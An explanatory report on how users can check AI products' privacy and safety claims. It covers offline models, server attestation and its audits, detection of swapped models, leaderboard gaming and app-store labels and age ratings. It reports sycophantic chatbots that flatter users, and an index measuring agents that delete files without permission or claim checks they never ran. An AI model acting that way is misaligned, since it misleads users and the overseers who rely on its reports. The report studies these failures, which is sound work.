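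Users can learn a little more about what a company stores on its servers by requesting a copy of their data. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, people have a legal right to such a copy, and the company must normally respond within a month. If the copy includes a chat that the company promised to have erased by then, the company broke its promise. A missing chat is much weaker evidence that the company erased it, because the company compiles the copy, and a system that failed to delete a record may also fail to find it. The download button in many apps may also provide less data than a formal request would, perhaps only the chats and account details.

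Users can also sign up with an email address that they give to no other service. If another company starts writing to it, the address probably leaked or somebody passed it on. This test doesn't show what happened to the chats.

### Running a model offline

Users can avoid the company's servers by running an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Free programs run the smaller ones on an ordinary laptop. After the download, the user can disconnect from the internet and ask a question. If an answer comes back, the model is running on the laptop, and the conversation can't leave the laptop while it is offline.

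Running a model on an offline laptop is the strongest privacy check available to a non-expert, and it doesn't depend on anyone's policy. Its main gap is that the program around the model could save the conversation and send it once the laptop is online again. Cautious users can block that program's network access or use a computer that never goes online.

If a product mixes local and remote processing, users can also turn on flight mode to see which features are local, since only those can work offline. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple Intelligence proofread text on the device but sent it to Apple's servers to summarise it. It did this in the background without telling the user, and it had no setting to keep all processing local.

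A downloaded model doesn't change unless the user replaces the file, so earlier test results remain valid. Someone with modest programming skills can test it 3,000 times overnight. However, keeping data private doesn't make a model accurate or safe. Models that fit on a laptop generally make more mistakes than the largest ones, and they lack the filters and parental alerts a company might add.

### Servers that prove which software they run

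The largest models don't fit on a phone or laptop, so the user's words have to go to a server that can read them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the company's system of that name in 2024, explains that outside researchers generally can't confirm a cloud service's promise not to log certain data. A later version of the service could also start logging that data without their noticing.

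Remote attestation is a partial solution. The details differ between companies, but the process goes roughly like this:

1. When the server starts, security hardware computes a fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the server's operator should be unable to copy.
3. The company lists the fingerprints of its approved releases in a public log, from which it can't remove an entry without detection.
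4. The user's phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log. Only then does it send the request, encrypted so that only the approved server can read it.

Apple also left remote login and general-purpose logging out of its servers, and it sends requests through an outside relay that hides the user's internet address. It promised to publish the software behind each fingerprint within 90 days so researchers could examine it.

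Other companies have followed. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a similar design for features such as summaries of unread messages, and Google has a system called Private AI Compute. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of its own requests would run in Google's data centres, with the full protections phased in over the summer.

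Users inspect almost none of this themselves. Their phones run the checks automatically, and users normally see at most a record of what happened. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, users can export a report that contains the data they sent and the attestation details, but the feature is off by default. Users can use the report to check that the app sent only the messages it should have, but few could interpret the attestation details.

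Specialists do the real inspection. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers them the source code of some components, tools for running the server software on a Mac, and up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws. Meta and Google hired security firms. These firms bring expertise, but their clients have a say in what they examine. Google's review, by ten consultants from NCC Group, left out the phone apps and one of the underlying computing platforms.

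### What outsiders have found

Before WhatsApp's service launched, another security firm looked for ways around its protections. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In one, the server loaded some configuration files after the hardware had taken the fingerprint, so a malicious employee could have used those files to add a program that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. Because of another flaw, an attacker who broke into a server once could have copied its attestation and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere in the world.

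Meta fully fixed 16 issues before the launch and partly fixed four. It left the remaining eight, which were minor or informational, and explained why. The audit counts in the system's favour, because Meta let outsiders inspect it and then fixed the important problems. But it also shows that a system can have a valid attestation and still contain a serious flaw that no user could have noticed.

In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review of Google's system, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that it gives users strong protection against rogue employees, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data if it decided to. Google designs the chips that do the processing and runs the central system that approves its servers. The phone relies on Google's internal systems to check a server's attestation instead of checking it itself. At the time of the review,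 Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so. The reviewers thought some dependence on the hardware's maker was unavoidable, because known methods of computing on data that stays encrypted are far too slow for modern AI. Meta's design has a comparable limit, since it isn't meant to protect against attacks in which Meta colludes with its hardware suppliers.

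Dittmar and colleagues, whose work Apple did not commission, found that Apple's servers did not behave entirely as documented. To show that it is entitled to use the service, a phone sends tokens designed to hide the user's identity. According to Apple's documentation, the servers verified that each single-use token derived from the device's longer-lived one, but requests still went through when the researchers substituted tokens from another Mac. The researchers could also use a single-use token two to five times, and the servers skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published source code.

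These findings show that live servers can behave differently from published code, but not that Apple kept or read anyone's requests. The researchers saw no sign that earlier requests influenced later answers. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

A public log is only useful if it works. The internet company Cloudflare maintains the log for WhatsApp's system, according to NCC Group (2025), so Meta doesn't keep its own record. In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of Meta's logs. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that 30 had never advanced beyond their initial state and ten had not started. This casts doubt on whether outsiders could verify much at the time, though, as TechRepublic points out, it doesn't mean Meta could read the chats.

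Even flawless attestation identifies only the software, and approved software may still do something users would object to. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this with a simulated photo-processing service. They built two versions and entered both in the log of approved releases. One processed each photo and kept nothing. The other also secretly computed a gradient, the adjustments a model would make to learn from the photo, and stored part of it. Both versions passed every check and returned identical files for all 27 test photos.

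The stored numbers were as good as a copy of the small version of the photo that the model had received, 64 pixels on each side. For one unit in the model's first layer, with weights *W* and a constant *b*, the gradients of the training error *ℓ* give back the input *x* by simple division:

$$x = \frac{\nabla_W \ell}{\nabla_b \ell}$$

Husain and Nguyen did not test Apple's real servers and don't claim that Apple does this. The trick also works only with a particular type of model and one photo at a time. Apple publishes its server software, so researchers might find such code, which a phone's automatic check never would. But they would have to find it in compiled programs, and Dittmar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't rebuild those programs from source code to confirm that the two match.

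Attestation is still better evidence than a switch on a settings page, because it greatly reduces the number of people who could quietly misuse the data. But it is evidence only about privacy and security, so a product can still give dangerous medical advice even when attestation shows exactly which software its server runs.

### Detecting a swapped model

A company can also change the model behind a product without telling anyone. Users can't reliably identify the model by asking the chatbot, because its reply depends on its training data and the company's instructions, and either may be wrong. A hidden swap matters for safety because a test result for the named model is weak evidence of how safe a cheaper substitute is.

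Most research on detection concerns services that sell programmers access to models, where a provider could charge for an expensive model and supply a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service's answers with those of a genuine copy of the model. A rank-based test scores each answer and checks where the service's answer ranks among many from the genuine copy. If both are the same model, every rank is equally likely. If the service's answers bunch at one end, something is different. The paper also cites Cai and colleagues, who found that providers can evade detection by swapping the model for only some requests or by using a compressed version of the real one.

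Honest providers also adjust their settings, which makes swaps harder to detect. They may make the wording more or less random, discourage repetition or add standing instructions. Such changes tend to affect all the answers a little, whereas occasionally swapping in another model produces a few answers very unlike the advertised model's. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, used this difference to detect swaps that affected only a small share of requests, with few false alarms about honest providers.

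*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests the same distinction with a method that estimates what share of the answers comes from another model. The estimate was 4% when the researchers slightly changed the randomness of the genuine model, and 53% when they replaced the model entirely. The second figure is far below the true 100%, but high enough to tell the two cases apart. The method also has trouble with extreme settings. It wrongly flagged the genuine model when the researchers removed the randomness altogether.

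These tests are practical for researchers and business customers who can send many controlled requests and, for some methods, run a genuine copy of the model for comparison. Someone using a companion app usually has no such copy and doesn't know the app's standing instructions. The company may not have said which model it uses, which leaves no claim to test.

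## Do popularity, user reviews and leaderboards indicate safety?

Few people run tests like these before they start using a chatbot. Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American users about how they had chosen their AI tools. Popularity was the main factor for 14 of them. Twelve mentioned how well a tool suited their needs, and seven mentioned its price. Ten of the 14 took popularity as a sign of better security and privacy. One felt fairly safe with tools as widely used as ChatGPT because any problem would affect all the other users too.

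The sample is small, all 21 participants came from one website that pays people to take part in research, and 18 used their favourite tool at least once a day, so the proportions may not hold for the general public. But the recruitment notice didn't mention security or privacy, so participants were less likely to be saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. When they described the information they would like instead, nine wanted to know who could see their data, and five wanted to know what the company stores, trains on or infers. Only four asked for independent evaluations, and one of those four wanted government and private certifiers to share the job, as they do for organic food.

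### What popularity can reveal

Popularity does carry some information about safety, because faults in a widely used product are more likely to be noticed. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation out of 100,000. An app with 1,000 conversations a day will produce it about once every 100 days, while a chatbot with a million will produce it about ten times a day. Far more journalists and researchers will also be watching the chatbot. A large company also has more to lose from a scandal.

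One of the interviewees had cut back on ChatGPT after learning that people's chats had turned up on Google in the summer of 2025. Those users had shared their chats by link and ticked an option that let search engines find them, probably without always understanding what it did. OpenAI removed the option soon after the press reported it. ChatGPT's popularity didn't prevent the problem, but it probably led to a faster fix.

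Having many users only helps expose faults that somebody can notice. If a company passes chats to advertisers, a million users are no more likely to see it happen than a thousand. People also choose popular products for reasons unrelated to safety, such as being free or coming with the phone, and a larger store of conversations is more attractive to thieves. Popularity isn't a reliable guide to accuracy either. ChatGPT came fifth of six when the British consumer organisation Which? tested AI tools in 2025.

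### Stars and laboratory scores

User ratings can be a poor guide to how well a product performs in tests, although they seem more informative than popularity because reviewers have at least tried the product. *Navigating by the Stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with Consumer Reports test scores. When two products were compared, the one with the higher user rating also did better in the tests only 57% of the time, against 50% by chance, according to CU Boulder (2016), de Langhe's university at the time. The ratings also didn't predict resale prices, although reliable products should keep more of their value. Many of the average ratings were based on too few reviews to mean much.

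Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, replied that the low correlation was unsurprising, partly because consumers differ in what they want and how they use ratings. They also questioned whether it mattered. Another reply, *Imperfect Progress*, argued that reviews often greatly improve people's estimates of quality, and that only a small minority consult Consumer Reports. Köcher and Köcher (2018) later replicated the low correlation, so the finding looks solid, and the disagreement is mostly about what it means.

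The critics have a good point about headphones, since a buyer who enjoys the sound has got what they paid for. The point is much weaker for safety, because a reviewer can enjoy a product without knowing whether it is safe. The study didn't measure safety separately, so it is only indirect evidence here. Still, if star ratings barely track the qualities that owners can notice, they are unlikely to track hidden ones.

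An app's average rating can include reviews of earlier versions, which may have used a different model and different filters. Developers also have some control over when the app asks for a rating, and asking just after a pleasant exchange will produce higher ratings than asking after an error.

### Reviews that companies buy

Some reviews are fake. Martens and Maalej (2019), in *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores*, posed as customers to question 43 sellers of fake reviews, and compared 60,000 fake reviews with 62 million reviews from Apple's App Store. The two sets differed in how often reviewers posted and how they distributed their star ratings. These patterns help a store's software detect fakes, but a shopper reading a few reviews can't see them.

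Fake reviews do more harm if sellers of bad products buy them more often than sellers of good ones. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through Facebook groups. Ratings rose during the campaigns. When the buying stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews went up, which suggests that many of the products were poor. A sudden run of praise for an unfamiliar product may therefore be a reason for suspicion.

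AI apps have had the same problem. In 2023 the security firm Sophos examined five apps that exploited ChatGPT's name and charged for functions that were available free elsewhere. It reported that apps of this type inflate their ratings through fake reviews and repeated requests for a rating before people have properly used the app. There seems to be no good estimate of how many reviews of AI apps are fake today.

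### When the product flatters the reviewer

Even honest reviews of a chatbot can mislead because, unlike a household appliance, a chatbot can get higher ratings by flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts. This tendency is called sycophancy.

Chatbots tend to agree with users partly because of how developers train them. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model. If people favour agreement even slightly, the chatbot learns to agree. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people comparing answers were more likely to choose one that matched the user's existing views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

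In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

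Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The tests it used to decide on a release did not include one specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI had far more data than any app store, yet it let user satisfaction outweigh a correct warning about quality.

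Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

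*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) found a similar result for political topics in more than 3,000 participants. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and saw them as unbiased, but saw the ones that disagreed as biased. Both papers studied brief conversations, so they can't show the effects of using a companion app for months. But for advice about quarrels or politics, a high satisfaction score may be weak evidence of quality, or even evidence against it.

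### How a preference leaderboard works

Preference leaderboards collect the same kind of judgment on a huge scale. The best known started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores, using a method that also takes account of how strong each opponent was. Leaving ties aside, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores, *s*:

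$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the overall ranking with 1507 points and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max was 22nd with 1480, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Under the rating formula, the leader would be expected to get about 54% of the votes in a contest between the two, so someone who switched from the 22nd model to the first might not notice much difference.

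Leaderboards that hide model names from voters improve on star ratings because voters can't simply reward a famous brand. But voters see only the answers, so their votes don't reflect what a company does with its data. A leaderboard of models also leaves out most of what distinguishes one companion app from another.

### The dispute over private testing

Companies care a great deal about their position on this leaderboard. In April 2025 Meta's new Llama 4 model ranked very high, but voters had seen a different version from the one Meta released. The leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

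Weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2 million votes on 243 models. It found that a few companies had tested many versions privately and could then choose to publish only the best one. Meta had tested 27 before the release of Llama 4. To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the operator. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

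If a company tests *N* equally good versions and publishes the best score, that score will on average be too high by

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] - s \approx c_N \, \sigma$$

where *s* is the true score, *σ* is the typical random error, and *c* grows slowly with *N*, from about 1.5 for 10 versions to 2 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The identical copies had margins of error of around 20 points, which implies a *σ* of about 10. At that level, the best of 27 identical versions would look about 20 points better than it was. In the ranking of September 2026, an extra 20 points would have lifted the 22nd model into the top eight.

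Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores didn't really differ, and that any company may test as many versions as the system has room for. It estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. The paper gives inconsistent figures for that simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

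Arena has the better argument about luck, since more votes make *σ* smaller and fresh votes after release correct a lucky score. But a company's versions normally differ, so private testing picks out the one that voters actually like best, and fresh votes won't correct that. If voters prefer flattery or confident formatting, the most flattering or confident version may win fairly. Willison criticised an early response from the operator for skipping over the incentive that private testing creates to game the system.

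Surge AI, which sells human evaluation of models and so has an interest in the matter, reports on its blog that its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One of its examples is the customised Llama 4, which answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis.

In May 2025, the leaderboard's operator, then called LMArena, published a policy that still let companies test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately. If a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the operator would mark the published score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes. It also promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking so that outsiders could reproduce it. These changes address lucky scores and secrecy better than they address the incentive to build models that please voters.

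Both sides have a commercial stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's contributors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks and to other businesses, and by June 2026 these sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

### Separating safety from popularity and ability

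Arena has since published evidence that votes are a poor measure of accuracy. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that combines preference with factuality, the correctness of the claims in an answer. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between the two and called them "largely orthogonal", meaning that you can't infer much about one from the other. Factuality is also a flawed measure, because a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims. The combined ranking is off by default, and visitors have to open the filters to find it, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*.

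Tests that developers present as measures of safety can have a similar problem. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether such tests measured anything beyond a model's general ability. For each of dozens of models, they combined results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. Then they calculated how closely each safety test's results followed that score across models.

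Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability. For a well-known test of truthfulness, the correlation was about 0.8. Chatbot Arena's ratings, which some researchers had treated as a measure of alignment (how well a model does what people intend), also rose with capability. Scores on some tests of bias and harmful behaviour didn't, and more capable models got worse safety scores on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they had more of that knowledge. The paper calls presenting gains in ability as progress in safety "safetywashing".

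A test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer wrong medical answers, which benefits patients. But a buyer who already knows that a model is among the most capable learns little more from a good score on such a test, and can't take it as a sign that the developer took special care. The models in the study are now old, so the exact correlations are out of date, but checking a new test for the same correlation is just as useful.

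One possible indicator of safety is the Alignment Index, which Arena introduced in October 2026. It compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which they carried out real tasks for users. It measures specific failures, such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have run checks that were never run. Users may not notice these failures before voting, so the index is a better way to assess safety than asking which answer people prefer.

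Arena reports that scores on the index improve from one generation of models to the next. Developers may be getting better at preventing these failures, but scores would also improve if the index mostly tracked capability. The index does seem to measure something other than popularity. OpenAI's models took the top places and Claude Fable came ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a month after Claude Fable 5 had led the vote. But the two lists may refer to different versions of Claude Fable, and one covers long tasks while the other covers chat.

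## How accurate are app store privacy labels and age ratings?

An app's page in Apple's App Store or on Google Play shows a privacy label, which summarises the data the app handles, and an age rating, which parents can use to block apps on a child's phone. Both are self-declarations that begin as a standard form the developer fills in, although they look official.

### From the developer's form to the privacy label

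Apple has required privacy labels since December 2020 and Google since July 2022. When developers release or update an app, they state which types of data it handles, such as location, contacts or messages, and why. The store publishes their answers in its own layout. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (Lin, Birrell and Juneja, 2023) compared the two designs and found that the stores define their terms differently. A developer can leave out a good deal and still fill in the form correctly.

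| Heading on the label | What belongs there | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Apple: Data Used to Track You | Data for targeted advertising, or data that goes to a data broker | Other kinds of sharing |
| Google: Data collected | Data that leaves the phone | Data that the company processes only momentarily, or that travels with end-to-end encryption |
| Google: Data shared | Data that goes to another company | Data for service providers, anonymised data, and data that the user explicitly agreed to share |

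Many small chatbot apps have no model of their own and send users' messages to a company that does. If that company counts as a service provider, Google Play's exception for service providers lets the developer truthfully say that the app shares no data.

Since November 2025, Apple's review guidelines have separately required apps to disclose clearly when they will share personal data with other companies, including "third-party AI", and to get the user's explicit permission first. The Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit that investigates large technology companies, describes one such notice in *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* (April 2026). The notice, in a chatbot from the App Store, warned that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, might process chats and uploaded images. Privacy labels don't name the companies that receive data, so users can learn more from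 such a notice than from the label. An app without one may still share data, since the developer may have ignored the rule.

Neither Apple nor Google vouches for the accuracy of its store's privacy labels. Apple introduced its labels with a note that it had not verified the information. Google tells developers that only they know enough to complete the form, though it may act against an app if it learns of a discrepancy. Some Android labels show that an app has had an independent security review, but Google warns that the reviewers may not have checked the developer's declarations about data.

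### Early audits

The most direct way to audit a label is to run the app, record the data it sends and look for types that the label omits. Lin and colleagues summarise several early studies of iPhone apps. One team compared the labels of 5,102 apps with the apps' code and behaviour and found that 67% didn't match. Another recorded the traffic of 1,687 apps and found that 16% sent data their labels didn't declare. The first figure is higher partly because that team also counted labels that gave incomplete purposes for the data.

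If a traffic test shows an app sending a user's location and its label doesn't mention location, the label is probably wrong. An app that sends nothing suspicious during the test may still send such data later, or from a feature the researchers didn't open. The test also can't follow data beyond the company's server, where a chatbot normally has to send the user's messages.

Other audits compare the label with the app's privacy policy. This takes less work and can cover very large samples, but it only checks one statement by the developer against another. The Mozilla Foundation found that almost 80% of 40 top Android apps had labels inconsistent with their policies. In a study of 354,725 iPhone apps, fewer than a third had both a label and a policy, and 88% of those showed possible discrepancies between the two.

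Wrong labels may be honest mistakes. In interviews with 12 iPhone developers, also summarised by Lin and colleagues, researchers found that developers misunderstood Apple's terms, forgot about some of the data and underestimated what other companies' code collected inside their apps. A user's data is just as exposed whether or not the error is deliberate, but stricter punishment alone wouldn't correct these mistakes.

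### What 6,051 Android labels left out

These audits date from the labels' first years, when developers were still getting used to the forms. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, July 2026) reports a newer comparison of labels with privacy policies. Khatun, Bello and their colleagues collected 9,162 apps from Google Play in August and September 2025. By their count, a third had no privacy policy, which left 6,051 to study.

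A language model read each policy and listed which of Google's 14 data categories the company said it collected and which it said it shared. The researchers checked the model against their own reading of 100 policies. The model scored 92% for collection and 91% for sharing on a measure that counts both missed items and false ones. The researchers then compared its lists with the labels, category by category.

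The label and the policy disagreed in 33% of cases for collection and 31% for sharing, usually because the label omitted something. For sharing, the label left out a category mentioned in the policy in 26% of cases, and the reverse happened in only 5%. Personal information, such as names and email addresses, was the worst category. About 70% of apps disclosed sharing it in their policy but not on their label.

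Agreement in the remaining 69% of cases sounds fairly good, but most apps don't share most kinds of data, so two documents that both say "no" nearly everywhere will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then for sharing

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.69 - 0.63}{1 - 0.63} \approx 0.16$$

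A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For collection, kappa was about 0.31, which is better but still weak.

The published figures are enough to work out roughly how 100 cases of possible sharing divide up, where a case is one category of data in one app:

| | Policy describes sharing | Policy doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing appears on the label | 7 | 5 |
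| Sharing doesn't appear on the label | 26 | 62 |

Before looking at the label, a user would expect the policy to describe sharing in 33 cases out of 100. A label that lists no sharing hardly changes that estimate, lowering it to 26 out of 88, or about 30%. A label that lists sharing is more informative, because it raises the estimate to 7 out of 12, or 58%.

The table probably makes the labels look somewhat worse than they are. If a policy said only that the company "may share your information", the researchers counted every category it collected as shared. They tried treating such phrases differently and report that labels still did worse on sharing than on collection. Lawyers also tend to write policies broadly, to cover things the company might do. Because of Google's exception for service providers, a policy that describes sharing and a label that doesn't can both be correct.

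The study's most striking figure, that over 90% of apps had at least one omission, deserves the least weight because an error in any of the 14 categories can make an app appear to have one. If the language model misread just 5% of categories at random, about half of all apps with consistent documents would appear to have at least one mismatch.

### Labels on AI apps

Audits of AI apps are few and small, and there seems to be no large study comparing their privacy labels with their network traffic. Wairimu and Iwaya's study covered only 16 health chatbots, too few to give a reliable rate for chatbots in general.

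A poster by Brigham, *Risks in the AI Companion App Ecosystem*, summarises a study that identified 489 companion apps in the two stores and examined 30 in detail. Some of the apps' developers reported collecting or sharing users' interactions, and training AI models on these interactions and on users' photos. Ordinary use can also reveal sensitive information. For example, choosing a male or female partner probably reveals a user's sexual orientation, but the label may record this only as "app interactions".

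When the app stores introduced their privacy forms, neither store offered "training an AI model" as a purpose for collecting data. A developer could put training under a broad heading such as analytics or app functionality, so users who want to know whether an app uses their data for training have to check its privacy policy and settings.

### From the questionnaire to the age rating

Age ratings also depend on the developer's answers to questions about content such as violence, sex and gambling. Apple calculates the rating from those answers itself. Google uses the International Age Rating Coalition, a group of rating bodies whose shared questionnaire produces a rating for each region, such as "Everyone", "Teen" or "Mature 17+" in the United States.

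Apple has changed its age-rating questionnaire several times recently. In summer 2025, Apple overhauled the form and added ratings of 13+, 16+ and 18+, according to Rechsteiner's *App Store* (2026), a report on the Swiss site macprime. The most relevant change for AI products took effect on 16 November 2026. Developers must now declare whether an app has a virtual companion that "engages a user in sexual or romantic content", according to Yildirim's *Apple to Place Stricter Age Restrictions on Dating Apps* (2026). Apps that do are rated 18+. Developers of existing apps have until 12 January 2027 to answer, so a companion app may still have a rating from before the question existed.

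The new question is an improvement, even though Apple relies on the developer to answer it. Previously, a developer who chose a low rating for a virtual girlfriend app could claim that the form was vague. To get the same rating now, the developer would have to answer a specific question falsely, which Apple can more easily treat as a breach of its rules.

### Virtual girlfriends for four-year-olds

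The largest study of companion apps' ratings comes from Deepsee.io, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable apps and websites. It labels companion apps "high risk" for advertisers, so it benefits if advertisers distrust the stores' ratings. PPC Land, a trade publication about online advertising, described the results in July 2026.

Deepsee.io analysed 4,346 listings, 1,464 on Google Play and 2,882 in the App Store. It found that 60% had ratings that made them accessible to minors, meaning Teen or lower on Google Play and 12+ or lower in the App Store. The share was about 77% on Google Play and 51% in the App Store. More than a third of the App Store listings had the lowest possible rating, 4+, including one called "ChatBot My Virtual Girlfriend".

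These figures come from titles, descriptions and ratings. An app whose listing promises a friendly character may be suitable for a twelve-year-old, so 60% is not the share of companion apps with a wrong rating. A 4+ rating for a virtual girlfriend is hard to justify, but finding out what share of the ratings are wrong would require testing the apps.

The comparison between stores is more informative because the product is roughly the same in both. Of the 306 apps Deepsee.io found in both stores, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ by Apple, and only four were the other way round. If these disagreements were random errors, they would split about evenly. Developers may have answered the two stores' forms differently, or the forms may turn similar answers into different ratings. PPC Land blames the developers' declarations, but the counts alone don't rule out a difference between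 the forms.

Other sources confirm some individual ratings. Protect Young Eyes' review for parents, *Character.AI*, lists the app as 18+ on Apple's App Store and Teen on Google Play. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that Lovey Dovey, which it calls the most lucrative companion product of 2025, also had a Teen rating on Google Play.

Apple's age ratings look much better when apps are weighted by popularity. Apps rated 17+ made up 49% of its companion app listings but had received 81% of the user ratings in that group, which Deepsee.io used as a stand-in for downloads because Apple doesn't publish download counts. Character.AI, PolyBuzz, Chai and Replika were all rated 17+. A teenager looking for a well-known companion app on an iPhone would therefore usually find an adult rating, and the worst mismatches were among obscure apps.

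9to5Mac reported that Grok was rated 12+ in the App Store when its animated companion, Ani, would describe virtual sex to a journalist. Even an adult rating can come with a misleading content summary. An undated review by Protect Young Eyes found that Replika's App Store page mentioned only mild, infrequent crude humour and left out the sexual features that users could buy in the app.

Ratings also change, sometimes to a lower age. In Deepsee.io's sample, 252 apps had changed their rating on Apple's store, and 132 of those had moved to a lower age, including 57 that went from 17+ to 4+. On Google Play, most of the 56 changes were to a higher age, but Replika went from Mature 17+ to Teen. PPC Land takes this as proof that the ratings follow developers' incentives. However, some developers may have removed adult features, and the study apparently didn't check whether the apps had changed.

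### Testing what the apps will do

The Tech Transparency Project tested "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Both stores prohibit them. The group uploaded AI-generated pictures of fictional women and asked the apps to undress them. In January 2026, in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, it reported 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store. One app that complied, DreamFace, was rated 13+ on Google Play and 9+ on Apple's store.

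In April the group tested the top ten results for searches such as "nudify" and "face swap". About 40% of the apps it tested in each store could undress women or show them in very little clothing, and 31 apps were rated suitable for minors. The group chose the searches to find bad apps, so the results don't show how common the problem is among AI apps in general. But if an app rated suitable for children produces a nude image in a test, its rating is wrong.

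For its third investigation, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the group created four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two in each store. In each store, one account had parental controls that limited it to apps for his age. Each account could still download dozens of nudify apps, and the group counted 135 in total. The controls depend on the ratings, so they can't stop an app whose rating is too low. Both stores blocked searches for "nudify" and "undress", but ordinary phrases such as "AI photo editor" still turned up nudify apps.

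Google said in April that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on its store. The coalition's formula does calculate the ratings, but it starts from the developer's answers. After the October investigation, Google said it had suspended apps that broke its rules and restricted related searches. Apple declined to comment in April, and in October it blamed developers who add forbidden features after its reviewers have approved an app. Three days after the group contacted it, Apple explicitly banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rule against hidden features.

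Apple's explanation is plausible for some apps, and it identifies a real weakness of checking apps only when they are submitted. A developer who builds an app on another company's model can also fill in the form honestly but incorrectly because, unlike a games studio, they may not know what content the app can produce. The chatbot with the notice about xAI had a 16+ rating when it produced a topless image for the group. Its developer replied that "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", tightened the filter and raised the rating to 18+.

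In July 2026 the American senator Jon Ossoff sent Apple's chief executive ten questions, including what part developers' own reports play in age ratings, how many employees work on the accuracy of ratings, and how Apple measures whether the ratings and parental controls work (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026). He cited a late 2024 review that in 24 hours found about 200 unsuitable apps with children's ratings. According to Engadget, they included AI girlfriend apps. The reviewer searched risky categories, so the count, like the Tech Transparency Project's figures, is not an error rate. Apple is in a far better position to calculate one, for example by testing a random sample of apps and publishing how many ratings it had to correct.

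### Using the labels anyway

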